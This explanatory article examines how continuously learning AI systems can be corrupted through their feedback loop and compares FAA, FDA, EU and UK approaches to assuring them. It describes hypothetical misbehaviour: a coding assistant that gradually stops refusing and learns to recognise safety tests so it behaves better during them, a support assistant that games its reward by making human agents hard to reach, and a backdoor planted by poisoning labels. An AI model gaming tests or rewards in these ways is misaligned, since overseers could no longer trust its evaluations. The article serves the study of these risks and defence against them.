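# Controls on the feedback loop of continuously learning AI systems: what they monitor and why they are argued to be needed

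## How a deployed AI system learns from its own use

During training, an algorithm uses data to adjust a machine-learning system's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs are good enough for the purpose. Most AI products stop learning at that point, and the developer fixes the weights, tests the result and releases it. Some systems keep learning after release from the ratings, corrections, clicks and outcomes that their use produces. Engineers call this continuous learning, or sometimes continual or lifelong learning.

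Continuous learning lets a deployed AI system keep up with changes in the world. A music service whose model stopped learning in January has no data on a band that first appears in June. But a system that learns from its use also learns from whatever goes wrong in that use, and its outputs shape some of the data it learns from next. This cycle is the feedback loop. Controls on the feedback loop are the operator's checks on who may supply feedback, how people turn it into training data, and whether a new version passes the required tests. They differ from static-model assurance, which is evidence gathered mainly before release that one fixed version is fit for a stated use.

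### One turn of the loop

Datawizz (2026), a vendor of software for retraining language models, gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that hands the conversation to a human agent when it gets stuck. The example comes from a product announcement that describes a design and reports no results. One pass through such a system's feedback loop has six steps, and something different can corrupt each of them.

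1. The operator serves a version of the model to customers. Its answers limit what evidence can come back. If the assistant wrongly tells people that a kettle has no warranty, few of them will file a claim, and the absence of claims will look like agreement.
2. The operator records what happens: questions, answers, ratings, edits, and whether the customer came back with the same problem. Anyone with an account can add to this record, including a competitor with a few hundred fake accounts. Honest customers can skew it as well, if the angry and the delighted press the rating buttons more often than everyone else.
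3. People or programs turn the record into a feedback signal, which is anything that training can use as data or reward. In Datawizz's design, a human agent's edit to a suggested reply becomes a preference signal (this answer is better than that one) and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. Labelers, human or machine, may apply their instructions unevenly. The scoring rule may also be a poor stand-in for what the company cares about, since some tickets stay closed because the customer gave up.
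4. A training program updates the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody has to interfere for this to go wrong. Training favors whatever raises the score, intended or not, and it can damage older abilities along the way.
5. The operator tests the new version. The tests it must pass before replacing the version in use are the update gate. Datawizz proposes testing against recent real traffic as well as a baseline suite. Recent traffic is realistic, but it comes out of the same record as the training data, so a campaign of fake complaints can end up in the exam as well as in the textbook.
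6. The operator releases the new version, often to a small share of users first. Haste is the main hazard here, along with having no way back. Rollback means returning to an earlier version and, where needed, removing the data that spoiled the later one. Once released, the new version starts producing the data for the next turn.

One cycle of the feedback loop can take months or hours. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, is near the fast end. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developer needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a version and collect the data for the next update. Those figures come from a paper by Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) in *Position*. The paper argues that many deployed reinforcement-learning systems, which are trained by trial and reward, should never stop learning.

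Cursor's update cycle is short partly because of its training method, regardless of how quickly programmers' habits change. The training tries to maximize J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], the average reward R for making suggestion a in situation s when the model has weights θ. It uses a policy gradient, which estimates how a small change in θ would affect that average, based on users' reactions to the current version's suggestions. The estimate is accurate only when the suggestions came from the current weights, so the developer has to collect new reactions each time the weights change.

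### Four arrangements, and which of them count

A *frozen model* keeps the weights it had when its developer tested and released it. Most chatbots work this way. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, praising a model during a chat does not change its weights.

Under *periodic retraining*, the operator collects data for weeks or months, trains a new version and replaces the old one. Behdin and colleagues draw performance over time as a sawtooth. Performance falls as conditions move away from the training data, until it reaches a minimum set by human experts. Retraining then raises it, and it begins to fall again.

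*Frequent or online weight updates* shorten the gap between versions to hours or eliminate it. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed an algorithm of this kind that assigns drivers to riders and revises its estimates in real time from the results. Behdin and colleagues describe it as the first documented case in ride-hailing and cite Lyft's figure of more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global rollout, the team ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live service and compare the outcomes.

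In the last arrangement, a *frozen model with a memory that accumulates*, the weights don't change, but the system stores notes about past sessions in a database and reads them back later. Transformer gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. The persistent agents that large companies began to sell in autumn 2026 appear to rely on the same idea. According to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*, OpenAI's Dots retain context across a user's projects, and Meta's Muse can remember details about a person and use them in later tasks.

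ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard vocabulary, defines continuous learning as "incremental training" of an AI system that "takes place on an ongoing basis during the operation phase" of its life cycle. Online updating clearly fits this definition, unlike a frozen model. Periodic retraining is harder to classify. The definition sets no minimum frequency, but rebuilding a model from scratch every quarter is not, strictly, incremental training. An accumulating memory fits even less well, because writing a note to a database isn't training.

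A definition that excludes periodic retraining or accumulated memory is too narrow for addressing concerns about the feedback loop. A quarterly rebuild on users' clicks passes one version's mistakes to the next just as an hourly update does, only more slowly. An agent that reads a false note tomorrow may act on it even though its weights haven't changed. A more useful definition of a *continuously learning system* is a deployed AI system whose weights, or other learned state, change repeatedly through data from its own use. This includes accumulating memory, and also periodic retraining if the data come from the system's use. A yearly refresh on new encyclopedia articles would not qualify. The boundary is blurry, since a developer that mixes last year's conversations into the training data for next year's chatbot is running a very slow loop.

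### Four failures, and ordinary drift

*Feedback poisoning* is submitting feedback in order to teach the system something its operator does not want. For example, a spammer can poison a spam filter by opening a thousand mail accounts, sending them his own advertisements and marking each one "not spam".

*Labeler drift* is a change over time in how the people or models that label data apply the same standard. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, a moderator might remove a certain insult in January but allow it in June, after five months of reading far worse. The training data then contain two standards, even though the rules haven't changed. If the company deliberately rewrites its rules on insults, the labels should change, and that is not labeler drift.

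*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the support assistant earns reward for every conversation that ends without involving a human agent. It can earn the same reward by solving the problem or by making human agents very hard to reach.

A *self-reinforcing error* produces data that appear to confirm it, so retraining keeps or enlarges it. For example, suppose a film service wrongly classifies a viewer as a fan of war films and shows her little else. She picks one from what is available, and the service records her click as evidence that the classification was right.

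From the outside, all four can look like *data drift*, meaning changes in the world that the system didn't cause. Behdin and colleagues distinguish changes that a system causes, such as a recommender shifting its users' tastes, from changes outside its control, such as seasons, aging hardware, market shifts, and new regulations. For example, questions about cancellation might double because the company raised its prices, which is drift, or because the assistant has been suggesting cancellation to people who asked about something else, which is an effect of the system.

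A chart of incoming questions would show the same spike whether or not the system caused it, but the remedies differ. Retraining on fresh data is the standard remedy for drift, but if the system caused the change, retraining may teach the next version that the change was normal. Not every change the system causes is an error, however. Each match Lyft makes moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next, and Lyft wants its algorithm to learn from the drivers' new positions.

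### How common this is in late 2026

AI systems routinely learn from use where feedback is plentiful and easy to collect and score. Recommendation services can tell immediately whether people click. Card issuers learn somewhat later which payments customers dispute, and they retrain their fraud models on that data. Most of this learning still runs through pipelines that people operate, and fully self-updating systems like Lyft's are less common than one might expect. Behdin and colleagues complain that most deployed reinforcement-learning systems are still trained, then frozen, and repaired only when they degrade, and that many services don't learn from the reliable feedback available to them.

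Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, rarely learn in use. Developers hold the weights fixed between releases, partly because of a defect in neural networks called *catastrophic forgetting*. Training a network on, say, French contract law adjusts many of the same weights that support its arithmetic or politeness, and those older abilities can collapse. Transformer reports that researchers first observed the effect more than 35 years ago in tiny networks, and that larger language models may be more prone to it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives forgetting as the reason current language models are largely static. It also warns that a model that kept learning could accidentally unlearn its safety training.

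IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the partial remedies into three families. Replay mixes old material into the new training data. Regularization slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Dynamic architectures add capacity for each new skill and leave the old parts unchanged. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model. According to Transformer, it works for small updates but not for large changes of skill. Google's experimental Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module changes its own weights during use whenever it receives unexpected input.

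Continual learning faces other obstacles besides forgetting. Transformer points out that if every user's feedback changed a public chatbot's weights, people would try to teach it racism. Business customers also want the behavior they paid for to stay the same. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's magazine. A lawyer writing in Mint guesses that only safety concerns still keep the laboratories from releasing continual learners. That seems to overestimate the technology, since much of the forgetting problem remains unsolved.

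As far as public reports show, no major developer has shipped a general-purpose language model whose weights change as people use it. The nearest claim came from xAI in February 2026. According to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model*, the new Grok had a "rapid learning" architecture and would improve continuously during the public beta, and Elon Musk asked users for feedback. The company disclosed few details, and the description fits frequent retraining on that feedback as well as it fits weights that change during a conversation.

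Research has gone further than products have. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, November 2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself, without the usual training, after studying its graded answers to mathematics problems. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The abstract claims that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found that every session started from the original weights, so the model was not building on earlier gains. The article also found that the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions and that no independent group had replicated the work. The practice problems came with grades, which customers' conversations do not.

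For now, continuous learning is reaching language models mainly through smaller, specialized systems. The startup Trajectory takes openly available models, adapts them to a client's business and periodically retrains them on failures from daily use. One of its first clients, Decagon, makes support assistants much like the one in the example above. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), conversations that the assistant failed to resolve and passed to a human are used to improve it. The legal-software company Harvey and the financial-software company Rogo already use the platform, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*. Trajectory plans to have lawyers, doctors and other specialists write the criteria for a good answer.

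## Freezing the model or approving its changes in advance

If a support assistant learns something false from its users, the company may lose some customers, but the same failure in cockpit or X-ray software may kill people. Aviation authorities have so far preferred models that do not learn in use, so that the version in service is always one that passed its tests. Medical-device regulators in the United States let a model change within limits they approved beforehand. Both approaches focus much more on checking the model than on checking the feedback that changes it.

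### How engineers assure a fixed model

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a camera system that finds the runway during a landing and warns the pilot when the aircraft is off line. The engineers first freeze the version by storing the weights, the surrounding software and the camera settings, so that anyone can later confirm that the system in the aircraft is the one they tested. Then they state which aircraft, kinds of runway and weather the system is meant for, and whether it is for use by day or night. Their findings apply only to those stated uses, and if all the tests took place in daylight, nobody knows how well the system works at night.

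Next, the engineers test the system on independent data, which are landings not used to train the model or to choose it over other candidates. A model can do well on familiar landings just by memorizing them.

Even when a system scores well, its engineers still have to argue from the scores to a safety claim, such as "this system is safe enough to advise pilots during daylight landings". In the United States, they make this argument to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, proposes building the argument around three properties from joint research with NASA and industry. *Intent* means that the written requirements match what people want from the system. *Correctness* means that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything else the system does is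 harmless enough to accept. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Testing is good at showing correctness, but a neural network may also do things that nobody asked for and that no test triggered.

Once the system is in service, the operator watches for drift. In aviation, this monitoring is part of the same continued operational safety program that tracks faults in the rest of the aircraft. If the manufacturer changes the model, it has to assure the new version too.

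### What a clean test result supports

The number of tests limits how strong the claim can be. Let *p* be the unknown probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen input of the stated kind. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

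The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure in those 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. The engineers would then need roughly 4,750 tests in total, with no second failure, to get back under 0.1%.

This bound applies only to the version tested. An update changes the weights, so engineers have to start the count again unless they can show that the change did not affect the tested behavior. A developer releasing a version every two hours, about Cursor Tab's pace, would have to run 36,000 tests a day to support the 0.1% bound for each version. It could reuse the same 3,000 inputs, but if the results help decide which versions ship, the inputs gradually stop being independent of the model.

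The number of independent tests is also easy to overestimate. Photographs from one landing share the same runway, light and weather, so 3,000 photographs from 30 landings are not 3,000 independent tests. If the camera system tends to succeed or fail on all the photographs from a landing together, *n* is 30 and the bound is about 10%.

No test program is long enough to show that the worst failures are rare enough. The customary target for large passenger aircraft is less than about one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, testing alone could support that figure only after 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers therefore normally also rely on evidence about the design and on backups that limit the damage when something breaks.

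### Why aviation puts learning in flight last

Neural networks provide very little evidence about their design. In conventional certification, engineers trace each detailed requirement up to a more general one, and eventually to what the aircraft has to do. The FAA points out that training breaks those links, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to a requirement. Engineers also struggle to analyze how a network might fail, because they may be unable to identify its abnormal behavior in advance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. Work on the report ended in September 2024, so it may miss recent progress.

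EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, emphasizes "learning assurance" in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Broadly, this means developers show that the process that produced the model, including the data and the training, was sound. This is a sensible substitute for inspecting the weights when they can't be interpreted. It would be much harder to provide for a system that kept training in service, because the process would then include every flight.

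The FAA distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays the same in operation, from *learning AI*, which continues to adapt. In its view, safety depends on whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. Engineers can finish assuring learned AI before it is used, but with learning AI, the agency writes, "it is not possible to qualify each version". Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or depend on safeguards in the operating environment, and the FAA regards both as research topics.

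Continuous learning also complicates responsibility for mistakes. Aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs, and the FAA notes that more of that responsibility shifts to them as software takes over work from pilots. A designer can hardly vouch for what the software learns in flight. Pilots also need a solid understanding of how the automation works and malfunctions, which is difficult to teach if its behavior keeps changing. If each aircraft learned separately, investigators who found a fault in one after an accident couldn't infer whether the rest of the fleet shared it.

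These reasons are strong, but they come from engineering judgment, and the roadmap reports no trial in which a learning system did worse than a frozen one. The FAA does not permanently rule out learning in flight, and suggests that new regulations might one day require active monitoring or recurrent certification. But it gives work on assuring learning AI a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected the methods to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. For highly critical learned AI, it thought internationally harmonized methods might be possible in three to five years. The agency planned to revise the roadmap periodically, but Version I still appears to be current.

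The FAA lets manufacturers record data in service, train a new version on the ground and install it after a new round of assurance. The agency sees benefits in this because the data can quickly reveal faults and show how urgent they are. The time needed to assure each update limits how often the system can be updated.

A camera system that improves in this way is learned AI in the FAA's terms, but it is still a continuously learning system. The FAA's rule keeps the feedback loop out of the aircraft in flight, but the loop can still run slowly through the manufacturer's engineers.

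### What freezing costs

While a frozen model is in service, airports resurface runways, replace lamps and build new terminals in the camera's view. Suppose that three years after release, 5% of landings involve lighting that the tests didn't include. The engineers have no evidence about those landings, so in the worst case the system fails on all of them, and the bound on the overall failure rate rises to 95% × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. The real rate is probably far lower, since a good model often copes with new lamps, but the original tests no longer support the 0.1% bound.

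The FAA expects developers to prepare for this by considering, before release, the full range of conditions that the product will meet during its life. That is reasonable for runways, which change slowly and with public notice, but much less so for card fraud, where criminals change their methods because the model catches the old ones. In the sawtooth that Behdin and colleagues drew, performance falls between retrainings and recovers with each one, so the performance of a model that never retrains would only fall.

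Freezing also preserves known faults. If engineers discover that the camera system misreads wet runways at dusk, the aircraft keep that fault until a corrected version passes assurance. The case for freezing is therefore strongest for a product whose surroundings change slowly and whose bad updates could be catastrophic, and much weaker where the surroundings change quickly and operators can easily reverse a bad update.

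Some engineers hope to make the choice between freezing a model and approving its changes in advance less strict by using *runtime assurance*, in which a simple monitor keeps a system's outputs within preset limits and a backup takes over when they stray. The FAA lists it as a research topic for learned AI, and asks why anyone would keep the backup in reserve if it can guarantee safe performance. One answer is that the backup may be safe but not very useful. It might, for example, abandon every doubtful landing. Limits on a learning system's outputs would also stop only the errors that cross them, and a runway warning that comes three seconds late may be well within them.

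### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Medical software has more reason than flight software to change often. Hospitals buy new scanners, and a model that works well in one population may work less well in another. But a manufacturer generally has to file a new marketing submission with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan* the agency has already authorized.

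The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans for AI. The agency finalized the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group's newsletter. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that wants its plan authorized has good reason to follow it. The December 2024 edition describes the three parts of a plan in detail.

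The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each justified and specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often updates will happen, and whether every device will receive the same change or each hospital's copy will adapt to local conditions. Eligible changes can include retraining on new data from the same patient population and adding support for another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for a program that reads chest X-rays couldn't turn it into one that reads brain scans.

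The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and check those changes. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Each change needs its own test, with a pass mark that the manufacturer sets in advance. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites that didn't supply any of it.

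The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. For instance, it might disclose that retraining on more scans of adults could make the program worse at reading scans of children.

FDA staff review the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can release any update that fits the plan without asking the FDA again, as long as it documents the change. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to carry out the changes exactly as planned. If a new version fails its pass mark and the manufacturer releases it anyway, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could then seize the product or go to court to stop its sale.

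The plan may include automatic updates, which the software puts into effect by itself. The FDA calls these "continuous learning", and StarFish Medical, a device-engineering company, describes the 2025 edition of the guidance in the same terms. The rest of the debate uses the term more broadly. If an engineer approves a quarterly update that came from users' corrections, the FDA calls the change manual, although the feedback loop is the same. The guidance covers both kinds of change, and in principle it allows anything from yearly updates to a device that adapts continuously as it receives new data.

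In practice, the FDA is more cautious about automatic changes. It says they add complexity but that it "will consider" plans that include them, and it suggests that manufacturers define guardrails for the range of automatic updates. It also recommends discussing such plans with the agency before submitting them.

The FDA asks manufacturers to include "real-world monitoring plans as applicable" in the update procedures, and the words "as applicable" leave room for plans with little or no monitoring. The 2022 law is firmer. It lets the agency require that a plan include a duty to notify when a device doesn't function as intended under the plan, though this helps only if someone notices the problem.

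### An example plan

Here is a hypothetical plan for a program that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Every three months, the manufacturer may retrain the model on new wrist X-rays of adults from client hospitals. Only the weights may change. Every hospital receives the same version, and an engineer approves each release. |
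| Modification protocol | Radiologists' final reports supply the training labels. The test set contains 2,000 X-rays from six hospitals that supply no training data, and CT scans have settled which of these wrists are broken. A new version must find at least 95% of the fractures and raise false alarms on at most 8% of the healthy wrists. Five hospitals use it for a month before the others receive it. |
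| Impact assessment | Retraining may help with common fractures but hurt with fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone whose breaks are easy to miss. A new version must therefore find all 60 scaphoid fractures in the test set. |

The plan is probably not strict enough for rare fractures, although it is stricter than it needs to be for most fractures. By the 3/*n* rule, a version that finds all 60 scaphoid fractures it is tested on could still miss up to 5% of scaphoid fractures in general. To lower that bound to 1%, the manufacturer would need about 300 confirmed cases, and the version would have to find every one.

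### Similar rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider planned from the start. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* triggers a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

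Because of the words "and its performance", a provider that writes only "the weights will change" hasn't determined much in advance. If it also records the range in which accuracy will stay, an update that moves accuracy outside that range loses the exemption, at least once somebody measures the change. The Act doesn't prescribe anything like the FDA's protocol for each change, and for many high-risk uses the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A European provider may therefore set the limits on its system's learning and judge whether they are adequate, while in the American procedure FDA staff review the plan. Article 15 of the Act deals with feedback loops directly, in a separate requirement.

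The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out what the regulator expects of banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The accompanying policy statement, *PS6/23*, treats dynamic recalibration, in which a model readjusts itself to new data, along with model changes in general. According to KPMG (2023), the regulator wants banks to assess these recalibrations cumulatively, over a period long enough to tell whether they need to intervene. A bank that looked at each day's adjustment separately might never see a reason to intervene.

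US medical-device law has a related safeguard. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan. A long series of small updates under the plan therefore can't shift the reference version. The reference can still change when the FDA clears a changed device in a later submission, but by then the agency has had a chance to review the changes.

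### When corrupted feedback drives an approved change

Freezing a model's weights between releases stops the fastest attacks, because a flood of false ratings can't change the model right away. But the false ratings may still be in the data when engineers train the next version. For example, pilots at one airport might routinely dismiss the runway camera's warnings because a badly placed fence sets them off, and the engineers might label every dismissed warning a false alarm. The next version may then warn less often at that airport, including when an aircraft really is misaligned. The engineers will test it before release, but if they also took the test labels from the pilots' dismissals, the new version will score better than the old one because it warns less.

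Freezing the weights isn't enough to support a static claim about an assistant that accumulates memory. The developer would also have to freeze the memory, or test how the system behaves with a wide range of memories, including false ones.

Advance approval has a different gap, because the regulator approves a method for producing changes before the data that will drive them exist. In the wrist-fracture plan, the radiologists' final reports supply the training labels, and a busy radiologist may look less closely at an X-ray the program hasn't flagged. Some of the fractures the program misses will then enter the training data as healthy wrists, and the next version will learn to miss more like them. The manufacturer will still have followed the plan, using the right patients and scanners and retraining on schedule.

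The test set is the only check on that version before it reaches the hospitals. In this plan it has a decent chance of working, because CT scans determined the test labels, so they don't change when a radiologist overlooks something. A cheaper plan might have taken the test labels from radiologists' reports at six other hospitals. That could satisfy the FDA's recommendation to use different sites, but it wouldn't help much if those hospitals ran the same program and their radiologists had come to rely on it in the same way, because the labels would contain the same mistake.

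Deliberate poisoning is harder for the plan to stop. Suppose someone with access to one client hospital's records relabels a few hundred fracture images as healthy, all of them with a particular mark in one corner. The retrained model may learn to ignore fractures whenever the mark is present. None of the 2,000 test images has the mark, so the new version can pass every test. The 3/*n* bound would be correct for ordinary X-rays but would not apply to marked ones.

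Later review may not catch the problem either. The FDA doesn't intend to reexamine whether changes made under an authorized plan were adequate, though it asks for a summary of them if the manufacturer files a new submission. The manufacturer must still investigate and correct faults under its quality system, but it has to discover them first, and complaints are an unreliable way to find fractures that nobody saw.

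A better plan could close part of this gap without a change in the law. The FDA already asks about data management, and a manufacturer could state under that heading who may supply labels, how it will check them and what will make it stop retraining. For the wrist program, it could send a random 2% of unflagged X-rays to a radiologist who can't see the program's output or the original report. If she found clearly more fractures than the original reports listed, the manufacturer would hold back the quarter's data until it knew why.

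## The arguments for and against controls on the feedback loop

Freezing a model and approving its changes in advance both focus on checking the model. A third position is that the operator should also control the feedback loop. Four arguments support this position, and each depends on different facts about the system. Some reinforcement-learning researchers hold a fourth position, that a deployed system is usually safer if it never stops learning.

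### Test results expire when the weights change

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware. It then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those flaws. Other users, most of them harmless, object when it refuses a request. The training rewards satisfied users, so CodeBot gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognize safety tests by their formal phrasing and be more careful during them. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, the evaluators' report no longer describes the system people are using.

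Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues formalize the problem in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). A system's answer to an input *x* is a random draw from p(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state, including its weights and stored memories. In a frozen system *z* stays the same, so a test of *x* remains informative. In a learning system *z* changes with experience and may differ between users, so the evaluators have tested only one of many possible states. Monitors can also go out of date. Engineers usually calibrate them on the released version, so the monitors may miss failures that only a later version can produce.

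This argument has two premises: updates can change the behavior that engineers tested, and engineers can't repeat all the important tests before each release. The second premise doesn't hold for the wrist-fracture program in the example plan, because its engineers have three months to test it on 2,000 X-rays. The premise is much more plausible for robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, describes exhaustive retesting as impractical because the possible inputs are so varied and the outputs are partly random.

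Engineers may need to rerun only some of the tests after an update. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, treats every change as a new claim that needs its own evidence, even if the change is a safety repair, but it doesn't require engineers to rerun every test continuously. To choose safely which tests to rerun, they would have to know which behaviors the update could have affected, and that is difficult when nobody can trace the weights back to a requirement.

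On its own, this argument justifies testing the model more often, but not inspecting the feedback. The reasons to inspect the feedback as well are mostly practical. The feedback changed the weights, and checking a week's ratings may take less work than retesting everything the model can do.

One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes "continuous assurance cases", which tie each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Evidence from use can then strengthen or invalidate a claim. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would make them cover the learning process as well as the finished model. A safety case for the support assistant might include the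 claim that no customer supplies more than 0.1% of a week's training data. The operator could monitor each customer's share directly and stop training if any share exceeded that limit.

### Users can write to the training data while the system runs

A developer who trains a model once can inspect the data and stop collecting it before training starts, but the operator of a continuously learning system has to keep collecting data. An attacker who fails to tamper with the data can therefore try again, and can query the live system to find out whether the last attempt worked.

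Suppose a filter catches each poisoning campaign with a probability of 99%, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that at least one of 100 campaigns gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A filter that is adequate for one round of data collection may therefore be inadequate over the life of a service. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because an operator that catches one campaign can close its accounts and look for similar ones, although the attacker can also learn from failures.

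Goemans and colleagues warn that malicious users could use data poisoning to make a previously safe model behave unsafely. The attack can look harmless. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, someone asks an AI chemistry tutor a series of apparently innocent questions that gradually weaken its refusals. The unsafe behavior may last long after the questions stop.

Another reason to check feedback before training is that the damage from bad feedback is hard to undo afterward. An operator can delete a harmful document from an assistant's memory, but Barez points out that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Rolling back to an earlier version avoids that problem, but it also discards anything useful the system has learned since then, and someone has to work out which version was still sound.

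The argument is weaker if outsiders can't contribute much. A hospital that takes its labels from twelve staff radiologists has to worry about a careless or dishonest employee, but not about thousands of anonymous accounts. A public service can get some of the same protection by limiting each account's influence. If no account can supply more than 0.01% of the training data, an attacker who needs 1% must control at least 100 accounts, which would cost $5,000 at $50 each. That would probably deter a casual attacker, but not a well-funded competitor.

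### The signal that trains the system may also judge it

Suppose the support assistant earns reward for closing tickets, and its operator judges it by the number of tickets closed. If the assistant learns to make complaining difficult, both its reward and that number rise. More frequent monitoring wouldn't help, because the operator would see the same misleading number sooner.

Training and evaluation can overlap closely, as they do in the code-completion system Cursor Tab. Behdin and colleagues report that after online training it showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is good evidence that the suggestions became more acceptable, but weaker evidence that programmers wrote better software, because the system also learns from reactions like acceptance. A model could raise its acceptance rate by offering only easy completions. Lyft's evidence is somewhat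 more independent, since the company compared its learning algorithm with another policy in live service and also found shorter pickup times.

Adding a second AI system as a judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the consequences of actions. When one of these models is used to evaluate another system, its value as evidence depends on whether it is independent enough of that system. A language model trained on the support assistant's customer ratings would be a poor judge of that assistant because it would probably share many of its mistakes.

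Tests can also become part of the feedback. Barez warns that if evaluators continuously test a system that learns from every interaction, it may learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe. The operator would have to keep test conversations out of the training data, and ideally make them hard for the system to distinguish from ordinary ones.

This argument doesn't apply if the operator has a trustworthy measure that the training never uses. In the wrist-fracture plan, CT scans provide one. For the support assistant, a person could call 200 randomly chosen customers each week and ask whether their problem was solved. The calls would be slower and more expensive than counting tickets, but they could show that the assistant was closing tickets without helping anyone.

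### Errors can compound between reviews

Suppose a resale site suggests a price of $150 for a used bicycle worth $200. Eighty percent of sellers accept the suggestion, and the rest sell for $200. The average recorded price is then $160, so the next version suggests $160. The error has fallen from $50 to $40, and after ten rounds it is about $5.

If every seller accepts the suggestion, all the recorded sales are at $150 and the error never shrinks. If sellers also take a little off the suggested price to sell quickly, each version suggests less than the one before. In a simple model, the error after *n* updates is

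eₙ = e₀ × gⁿ

where e₀ is the initial error and *g* is the share of the error that returns through the feedback. The error shrinks if *g* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first bicycle example, *g* is 0.8.

The speed of the loop matters because *n* is the number of updates. A system that updates every two hours goes through 1,080 updates in 90 days, so even with *g* at only 1.001, an error would nearly triple between quarterly reviews. A system that retrained once in that time would increase the same error by a negligible 0.1%.

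Real systems are more complicated, and *g* can change as users react. Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow the term *attractor* from dynamical systems theory for a set of states that a system tends to move toward and stay in. User feedback can make a bad attractor harder to escape by rewarding the behavior typical of it. They also consider it plausible that some learning systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in experience lead to very different behavior later. They present both as possibilities and say that how common they are is an empirical question.

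One proposal is to run a learning system through long simulated histories before release, pausing its learning at intervals to test it. Developers would use the results to train monitors that predict where a live system is heading, and could add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when the predictions become unreliable. But successful simulations can't prove that there is no bad attractor, a harmful state that the system tends to settle into, because real users may supply a history that nobody simulated.

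Errors are less likely to compound if enough feedback comes from sources the system doesn't influence. The independent sellers were such a source in the bicycle example. Frequent reviews also help, as long as the reviewers look at data the system hasn't shaped.

### How well the evidence supports these arguments

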